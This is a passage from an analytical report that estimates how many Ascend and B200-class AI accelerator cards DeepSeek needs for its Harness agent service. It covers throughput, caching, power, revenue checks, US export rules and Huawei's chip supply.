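With 8 streams per card, a token takes about 3 milliseconds on either chip. 快科技's *Kimi K3也为国产AI芯片优化* (2026) gives the Ascend 950DT a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, half of the B200's. If fetching data from memory took up most of each step, the Ascend would produce about 50 percent of the B200's output, but it produces 93 percent. Most of the 3 milliseconds must therefore go to work that takes about as long on both systems, such as passing data among the 64 cards and starting each operation.

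Each extra stream adds work, and the time that work takes does depend on the chip. The card searches the stream's stored keys, reads the entries it selects and does the arithmetic for the new tokens. Going from 8 to 256 streams adds 22.9 milliseconds to the time per token on the Ascend and 6.5 on the B200. Each extra stream therefore adds about 0.09 milliseconds on the Ascend and 0.026 on the B200, or 3.5 times as much on the Ascend.

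With few streams, this difference is small next to the 3 milliseconds that both systems need. With 256 streams, the added work takes up most of the time, so the Ascend's share falls to 36 percent. If the trend continued at higher loads, the share would approach 28 percent. This is between the Ascend's 50 percent of the B200's memory bandwidth and its 18 percent of the B200's eight-bit arithmetic speed.

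Better software can close only part of the gap. DeepSeek spreads the experts over 64 cards so that each card has fewer parameters to fetch at every step. In its tests, this produced more output at every load than spreading them over 8 cards. But according to the company's documentation, once memory bandwidth no longer limits the speed, spreading them further only adds communication between cards. The published code runs up to 5 percent slower than the version DeepSeek uses itself, so the charts slightly understate what the live service can do.

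Comparing the cards at the same number of streams understates the B200's advantage, because its users get their replies faster. At 64 streams, the B200 delivers about 280 tokens a second to each user, more than twice the Ascend's 131. If the B200 only had to match the live Ascend service's 137.9 tokens a second per user, it could handle about 190 streams and generate about 26,000 tokens a second, three times the Ascend's output. The 42 percent that DeepSeek reported suggests that it does not load its comparison cards that heavily. If it did, Harness would need only 200 to 410 of them for decode.

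In prefill, the ratio of the Ascend's throughput to the B200's hardly changes with load. It is 37.6 percent with a batch of 8,192 tokens and 36.5 percent with a batch of 32,768. Even the smallest of these batches gives both chips plenty of arithmetic to do. In live service, the ratio was 33 percent.

It is still well above the 18 percent implied by the chips' peak speeds, because the B200 uses less of its peak. At 78,000 tokens a second, the B200 performs about 1,250 trillion operations a second, or 28 percent of its eight-bit maximum, compared with about 52 percent for the Ascend. This count leaves out attention, which adds work on both chips. With DeepSeek's attention library, the Ascend reaches 425 trillion operations a second in prefill and the B200 reaches 1,350 trillion, so the Ascend is again about a third as fast.

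### Allowing for busy hours

No service runs at full load all day. Office workers send most of their requests during working hours, and DeepSeek needs enough cards for the busiest hour. It also needs spare cards for sudden surges and broken machines. Agents that run overnight even out the load, but DeepSeek has not published how Harness's load varies by hour.

If the busiest hour has 1.5 times the average traffic, and DeepSeek wants its cards to be no more than 90 percent busy in that hour, average utilisation over the day is 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 60 percent. This raises the estimate to about 3,000 to 4,000 Ascend cards or 1,100 to 1,600 B200-class cards. At 50 percent utilisation, the estimate is about 3,600 to 4,800 Ascend cards or 1,400 to 2,000 B200-class cards.

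DeepSeek can handle part of a surge in demand by letting replies slow down. Going from 64 to 128 streams raises a B200's output by a third, and each user still gets about 186 tokens a second. On an Ascend, the same step adds only 9 percent and cuts each user's speed by almost half, to 71 tokens a second. A service running on Ascends therefore needs more spare cards to keep the same speed at busy times.

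DeepSeek can use the cards that would otherwise stand idle at night for other work, such as processing large batches of text that nobody is waiting for. These cards still count towards the number it must own or rent.

### Checking the estimate against revenue

DeepSeek's revenue figures provide a check on the number of cards needed. At off-peak prices and a 97.2 percent hit rate, 92 trillion tokens would bring in about 6.2 million yuan a day if output is 0.5 percent of the total, and 8.0 million if it is 1 percent. Dividing that revenue by 24 hours and by the revenue per card-hour gives the number of cards. For comparison, the formula below uses DeepSeek's assumption of 80 percent load for prefill and the chart rates for decode.

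| | Ascend cards | B200-class cards |
|---|---|---|
| From revenue per card-hour | 2,200 to 2,800 | 810 to 1,050 |
| From the formula | 2,070 to 2,700 | 770 to 1,070 |

The two methods agree within about 6 percent. They are not fully independent, because DeepSeek must have calculated its revenue from throughput. But 钛媒体 read the decode rates in the formula from charts by eye, and a large error in them would have made the two results differ more.

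The same figures suggest that output makes up about 0.7 percent of all tokens. At 80 percent load, an Ascend doing prefill earns about 127 yuan an hour, and a comparison card doing prefill earns about 381. Both exceed the published averages of 117.9 and 318.1, so the cards doing decode must earn less. An output share of about 0.7 percent is the one that fits both averages and Huatai's ratio of 42 percent. It implies decode rates of about 7,300 and 17,500 tokens a second, close to the 8,400 and 17,900 from the charts.

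Because the published numbers are rounded, the output share could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9 percent. The calculation assumes that both types of card served the same mix of requests with the same hit rate. It describes DeepSeek's wider traffic, and the output share for Harness may be higher or lower.

The October data give another estimate. At DeepSeek's dollar prices, Harness would bring in between $930,000 and $1.21 million a day. At $38 of revenue per card-hour, that would take 1,020 to 1,320 cards. Harness handles 59 percent as much traffic as the October cluster did, so by the same calculation the whole cluster had about 1,700 to 2,200 cards.

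Those cards were probably mostly from Nvidia. At the ratio between DeepSeek's dollar and yuan prices, 38 dollars is about 253 yuan, more than twice what an Ascend earned in December. If all of them were B200-class, then by the formula they would have needed to run at 67 to 74 percent of full load to serve 155 trillion tokens a day, somewhat more than the 60 percent assumed above. DeepSeek may have calculated the 155 trillion from a busy period rather than a whole day, in which case the real average load was lower. The hit rate in October may also have been different.

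### What changes the estimate most

The following table starts from a middle case and changes one assumption at a time. In the middle case, 97.2 percent of the input comes from the cache, output is 0.75 percent of all tokens, utilisation is 60 percent and V4.1 Flash processes all the tokens.

| Assumption | Ascend cards | B200-class cards |
|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 3,500 | 1,400 |
| Cache hit rate of 99% | 2,300 | 970 |
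| Cache hit rate of 95% | 5,000 | 1,900 |
| Cache hit rate of 90% | 8,400 | 3,000 |
| No caching | 70,000 | 23,500 |
| Output 0.35% of tokens | 2,600 | 980 |
| Output 2% of tokens | 6,100 | 2,600 |
| Utilisation of 80% | 2,600 | 1,000 |
| Utilisation of 35% | 6,000 | 2,400 |
| V4 Pro handles 10% of tokens | 4,800 | 1,900 |
| V4 Pro handles all tokens | 16,500 | 6,200 |

In the middle case, one B200-class card serves about 1,100 daily users, and one Ascend serves about 440.

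The cache hit rate can change the number of cards needed more than anything else in the table. A fall from 97.2 to 90 percent multiplies the uncached input by 3.6 and more than doubles the number of cards. Harness's own rate could be higher or lower than the wider service's.

Raising the output share from 0.75 to 2 percent increases the number of B200-class cards needed by 90 percent and the number of Ascends by 76 percent. The increase is larger for B200-class cards because decode makes up more of their work.

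The rows for V4 Pro are the least certain. They are based on the assumption that a card's speed falls in proportion to the model's active parameters, so prefill takes about six times as long, and decode about three times as long, as on V4.1 Flash. On that basis, sending a tenth of the tokens to V4 Pro raises the number of cards needed by more than a third. The real effect could be larger, because V4 Pro also stores more data for each token of context, so a card may have room for fewer streams.

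A public benchmark shows much higher throughput for V4 Pro. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt on B200 cards, with each user getting 50 tokens a second. That is about 1,085 tokens a second per card. If V4 Pro handled all of Harness's uncached input and output at that rate, it would need 32,000 to 37,000 B200 cards even at full load.

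That figure is pessimistic for DeepSeek's own service. The benchmark used the public program vLLM only six weeks after the model came out, and throughput had already risen from 300,000 tokens per megawatt on the day of release. DeepSeek's software spreads decode over far more cards and has had months of further tuning. The large difference shows that two companies running the same model on the same cards may need very different numbers of them.

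The estimates also assume that the service runs on one type of card, but DeepSeek uses both. Shan and colleagues report that Huawei chips have handled part of its official API since the release of V4. If each type took half of the Harness tokens in the middle case, DeepSeek would need about 1,750 Ascends and 690 B200-class cards.

### How much power the cards use

Shan and colleagues estimate that a B200 needs about 2.17 kilowatts of power, including its share for the rest of the server, cooling and other data-centre overhead. At that rate, 1,000 to 2,000 cards need 2.2 to 4.3 megawatts.

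Running at that level all day would use 52 to 104 megawatt-hours, or roughly one watt-hour per million tokens. Divided among 1.54 million users, the total is 34 to 68 watt-hours each, enough to run a 10-watt LED bulb for about three and a half to seven hours. Actual consumption is probably lower, because 2.17 kilowatts is the supply a data centre must provide for each card, and a partly idle card draws less. But the estimate leaves out the disks that hold the cache.

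There is no comparable measurement for the Ascend 950DT. 快科技 reports a calculation in which the Ascend produced more tokens per watt than Nvidia's B300 when running Kimi K3, another large Chinese model. This is weak evidence because the calculation used the chip's specifications instead of a test. If an Ascend needs 50% to 100% as much power as a B200, 2,500 to 5,000 Ascends would need 2.7 to 11 megawatts.

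## How DeepSeek finds the chips and limits demand

One or two thousand B200-class cards would be a small purchase for DeepSeek, which recently raised more than 100 billion yuan, according to 21世纪经济报道. But the United States bars most sales of such cards to China, and Huawei cannot yet make enough of its own. 虎嗅网's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026) cites a July 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

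Rental prices support Liang's account. The price of a one-year lease on an H100, an older Nvidia card, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, 大G看科技 reports. DeepSeek's October data put its revenue at $38 per card-hour. That figure is calculated from list prices, and the cards were probably newer than the H100, but DeepSeek could pay several times the H100 rate and still earn a large margin.

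### Nvidia cards and the limits on renting them

The United States banned sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, a chip with slower links to other chips, for Chinese customers, and the US banned those sales too a year later. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia still ships some cards to China. The market research firm IDC counted 678,000 in the first half of 2026, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier.

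DeepSeek has not published how many Nvidia cards it owns or rents. An industry source told 21世纪经济报道 that DeepSeek trained V4 mostly on rented H200s, while 虎嗅网 writes that the company kept its main training inside China when competitors moved theirs abroad. Both accounts can be true if DeepSeek rented the H200s from Chinese data centres. It is harder to tell where the cards used to serve customers are located. If the comparison card in the December data is a B200, DeepSeek may be renting B200s outside China.

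Until November 2026, US controls covered the sale of chips but not renting them remotely. The American think tank IFP estimated that by the end of the year Chinese companies would be able to use the equivalent of about 1.05 million H100s abroad, three quarters of them in Southeast Asia.

These arrangements began to fall through in early November, when Oracle cancelled a five-year lease with the Chinese internet company Tencent after US officials objected. The lease covered about 100,000 chips and was worth about $7 billion. A new rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries.

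BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a US licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside China that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to apply, until about 17 February 2027. The rule's summary lists an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but not for inference in general.

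The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US measure based on a chip's speed and the number of bits in each operation. About 330 B200s or 750 H100s would reach it. The middle estimate is that Harness needs about 1,400 B200-class cards, so DeepSeek could not serve all of Harness's demand from one foreign data centre without exceeding the limit.

Spreading the work over five smaller sites would be difficult too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence no matter who the data centre's customers are, with an exception for companies based in the United States. A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop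 shipping to the four Southeast Asian countries.

DeepSeek probably has less to lose directly than ByteDance or Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, because both relied heavily on foreign data centres. But those companies now have to look for chips in China, so DeepSeek faces more competition for Ascend chips even if it rents nothing abroad. 大G看科技 cites an estimate that replacing the Southeast Asian capacity would take 500,000 to 620,000 high-end Chinese cards, close to a year's deliveries from all Chinese makers.

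### Huawei's output and the site at Ulanqab

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT cards at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources. The site is in Ulanqab, which has cheap land and electricity and a cool climate, as Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) explains.

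The 160,000 Ascend cards would fill only part of a site planned for about a gigawatt of power. If each card needs 50 to 100 percent as much power as a B200, together they would need 170 to 350 megawatts. The middle estimate is that Harness's November traffic needs 3,500 Ascends, so 160,000 could serve about 46 times that traffic, or 70 million average users.

Filling DeepSeek's order could take Huawei more than a year, according to the same Bloomberg report, as relayed by Сизов (2026) in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*. Shortages of parts such as high-end memory would limit Huawei to hundreds of thousands of 950DTs in 2026, and Huawei has other customers too.

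The scarce part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) identified it as the bottleneck. 大G看科技 cites an estimate that only 20 to 30 percent of the HBM3E chips made in Chinese factories are usable, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 finished cards a year. DeepSeek's planned order would take more than half of those cards.

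IDC's higher count of 572,000 Ascend shipments in the first half of 2026 covers every Ascend model, including older ones that can use other kinds of memory or stocks that Huawei bought earlier. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how many of the newest cards Huawei can make.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, expects the gap between Huawei and Nvidia to persist. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two figures for 2028 gives Nvidia about 100 times as much total computing as Huawei.

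That gap matters a great deal for China's position in AI, but much less for Harness, which needs a little over 1 percent of the yearly output possible under the HBM estimate. Xu Zhijun, a rotating chairman of Huawei, said in October that the company was far from meeting domestic demand for Ascends. He expected global supply and demand to balance in 2029, and perhaps later in China.

DeepSeek already runs live traffic on some of the new 950DT cards, though it has not said what share. 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) gives the cards' launch date as the fourth quarter of 2026, so DeepSeek was using them in live service within about two months of launch. Its engineers could move quickly because they had already prepared the software, publishing six basic components for the Ascend 950 in September.

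### Peak prices and usage caps

DeepSeek introduced separate peak and off-peak API prices on 17 August 2026. V4.1 Flash costs twice as much at peak times.

A service needs enough cards for its busiest hour, so moving work to quieter hours saves cards even if total use stays the same. The middle estimate assumes the busiest hour has 1.5 times the average traffic. If higher prices reduced that to 1.2 times, Harness would need about 2,800 Ascends instead of 3,500, or 1,100 B200-class cards instead of 1,400.

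It is hard to say how much work will move to off-peak hours. The average Harness user would pay about 5 yuan a day at off-peak prices and about 10 at peak prices, and few people will put off fixing a bug until the evening to save 5 yuan. A company that summarises thousands of documents has more reason to wait, and Harness's scheduling plugin makes it easy to run such jobs at night.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said that a lack of high-end computing limited how much V4 Pro traffic it could serve, and that V4 Pro's price would fall once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later that year. Its plan in September to send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash would have saved chips.

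Free users of the app and website met stricter limits from 16 November. 21世纪经济报道 and 凤凰网 describe the main ones:

- A single input can have at most about 40,000 characters.
- Users can no longer continue a long conversation after seven days without activity.
- There is a daily limit on use, which people can reach in less than two hours of continuous use.

The first two limits would save a lot of prefill. A 40,000-character document in Chinese is probably 25,000 to 40,000 tokens, all uncached when a user first pastes it in. The average request in the December data had only 2,760 uncached tokens. The seven-day limit matches how long DeepSeek keeps stored results for chatbots. After seven days, the model would have to process the whole conversation again to answer another question.

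That makes saving computing a likely motive, but neither report gives a reason from DeepSeek. 21世纪经济报道 treats the caps and at least eight service interruptions since the start of October, one lasting almost five hours, as signs of a computing shortage. Interruptions can also come from software faults, so they are weaker evidence of a shortage than the caps.

There is no evidence that Harness caused the caps. They came eleven days after DeepSeek published the Harness figures, but also on the day BIS filed its rental rule, and the timing could be a coincidence in either case. The caps do not apply to the official API, which Harness uses. They may even lead some heavy users to use Harness, where users pay for what they use.

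### What else needs the same chips

Harness was probably a minority of DeepSeek's API traffic in October. If its number of users grew steadily between the published figures, it had about 780,000 on 20 October, when DeepSeek reported 155 trillion tokens a day for one V4.1 Flash cluster. At 60 million tokens each a day, those users would have accounted for about 47 trillion. The other 108 trillion would have come from elsewhere, such as coding tools that connect to the same API. With a similar mix of input and output, that traffic would need about 1,600 B200-class cards, somewhat more than Harness needed in November.

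The chatbot probably needs fewer cards. Handling all of DeepSeek's traffic from February 2025 on V4.1 Flash would take only about 250 B200-class cards, at the same card speeds and 60 percent utilisation, though the chatbot may have grown severalfold since then. Free users bring in no revenue, so limiting their use is an obvious way to save computing.

Training a model with a trillion parameters takes a cluster of about 10,000 cards for several months, according to 21世纪经济报道. That is around seven times as many cards as Harness needs in the middle case. Researchers also need cards for the many small experiments that come before a large run.

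Training and inference compete directly for chips only if they use the same kind. DeepSeek has so far relied on Nvidia for training, and in September one of Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek had no current plans to train on the 950DT. But in December 21世纪经济报道 cited several sources saying that DeepSeek would train its next large model on the next generation of Ascend chips. The plan may have changed, or the later report may refer to a successor of the 950DT.

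Training on Huawei's chips would be difficult. 虎嗅网 reports that DeepSeek tried it in 2025 with a planned model called R2 and ran into instability, software problems and slow communication between chips. More recently, according to the same report, V4 Pro's post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from a large body of text, ran successfully on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage, is a harder test of the chips.

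China also has many idle AI data centres, with average chip utilisation of only about 30 percent, but few would help DeepSeek. Zhou Zhengang of IDC told 21世纪经济报道 that some local centres bought mostly low-end and mid-range cards, which cannot support agents with long contexts. An industry source told the same newspaper that running a model from the Chinese company Zhipu on Chinese servers made before 2026 could cost twice what Zhipu charges for the tokens.

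### Whether supply can keep up

People who expect efficient software to limit DeepSeek's need for chips can cite the company's own history. Harness uses 119 times as many tokens as the whole service did in February 2025, but only about twice as much arithmetic, excluding attention. Caching accounts for much of the difference.

Other companies are still finding ways to save large amounts of computing. 新浪科技's *Agnes破解算力困局，不加卡，长文本预填充提速至3.54倍！* (2026) describes how Agnes modified SGLang, a public inference program, to run a model on pairs of ordinary Nvidia cards. Processing a new 512,000-token input went from taking 232 seconds to 66, and average output in live service rose by about 73 percent. The article promotes Agnes's work, and changes in customer traffic may explain part of the rise in output.

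DeepSeek has less room for such gains because it has already made many of them. It stores its cache at four bits, and since late November its attention software for the Ascend has used 98.5 percent of the available computing power in prefill and 86.1 percent in decode. Further large savings will probably have to come from new models, as they did with V4.1 Flash.

Those who expect a shortage argue that use grows faster than efficiency. 新浪科技 cites a former researcher at the think tank RAND, who calculated that ten times as many users, each using AI ten times as intensively, need almost 100 times as much computing. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that argues for keeping the export controls, predicts that China's chip shortage will get worse because demand is growing exponentially. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects about two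 more years of shortage.

Evidence from DeepSeek's competitors supports this view. Zhipu cut its inference cost per token by about 80 percent in the first half of 2026, yet its gross margin fell from 50 to 26.4 percent. Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions three days after it released Kimi K3 in July, because demand was close to what its cards could handle.

The hundredfold calculation is too pessimistic for longer tasks. Extending the earlier 100-step example to 200 steps multiplies the input tokens by 3.6, but the new text by only 1.9 and the model's output by about two, so the number of cards needed would roughly double. But running ten agents side by side instead of one takes ten times as many cards, because each agent has its own new text and output.

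The following scenarios start from the middle estimate and multiply the number of users by ten, to 15.4 million a day. The last column compares the number of Ascend chips needed with the 160,000 that DeepSeek plans to install.

| Scenario | Ascend cards | B200-class cards | Share of the planned 160,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the users | 35,000 | 14,000 | 22% |
| The same, with tasks of twice as many steps | 70,000 | 28,000 | 44% |
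| The same as the first, with a cache hit rate of 90% | 84,000 | 30,000 | 53% |
| The same as the first, with a model the size of V4 Pro | 165,000 | 62,000 | 103% |
| The same as the first, with ten times as many agents per user | 350,000 | 140,000 | 219% |
| Ten times the users, a 90% hit rate and a model the size of V4 Pro | 466,000 | 162,000 | 291% |

Fifteen million daily users is plausible, since Tencent's WorkBuddy already had 32.4 million monthly users in September. If nothing else changed, the planned Ascend cards could serve them with plenty of capacity left over. But 14,000 B200-class cards would be six to eight times as many as the October cluster probably had, so DeepSeek could have enough cards on order and still run short for months.

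A lower hit rate is the easiest of these problems to prevent. DeepSeek controls how long it keeps stored results, and it can design Harness to leave the start of the context unchanged. Plugins that rewrite the context are harder to control, but their users pay 50 times as much for a token that misses the cache as for one that hits it.

A larger model is a more serious risk because competition could force DeepSeek to offer one if customers start to prefer models the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A larger successor might still cost less to run than V4 Pro, though, because the number of cards depends mostly on the active parameters.

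The speed of delivery may matter more than the size of the order. If Huawei delivered all 160,000 cards evenly over one year, DeepSeek would receive about 13,000 a month. Serving ten times as many users would take about 31,500 more Ascends than Harness needs now, or at least ten weeks of deliveries even if every card went to Harness. At October's growth rate, the number of users would increase tenfold in seven weeks. That rate is unlikely to last, but even growth at half that rate would use up most of the new cards as they arrived.
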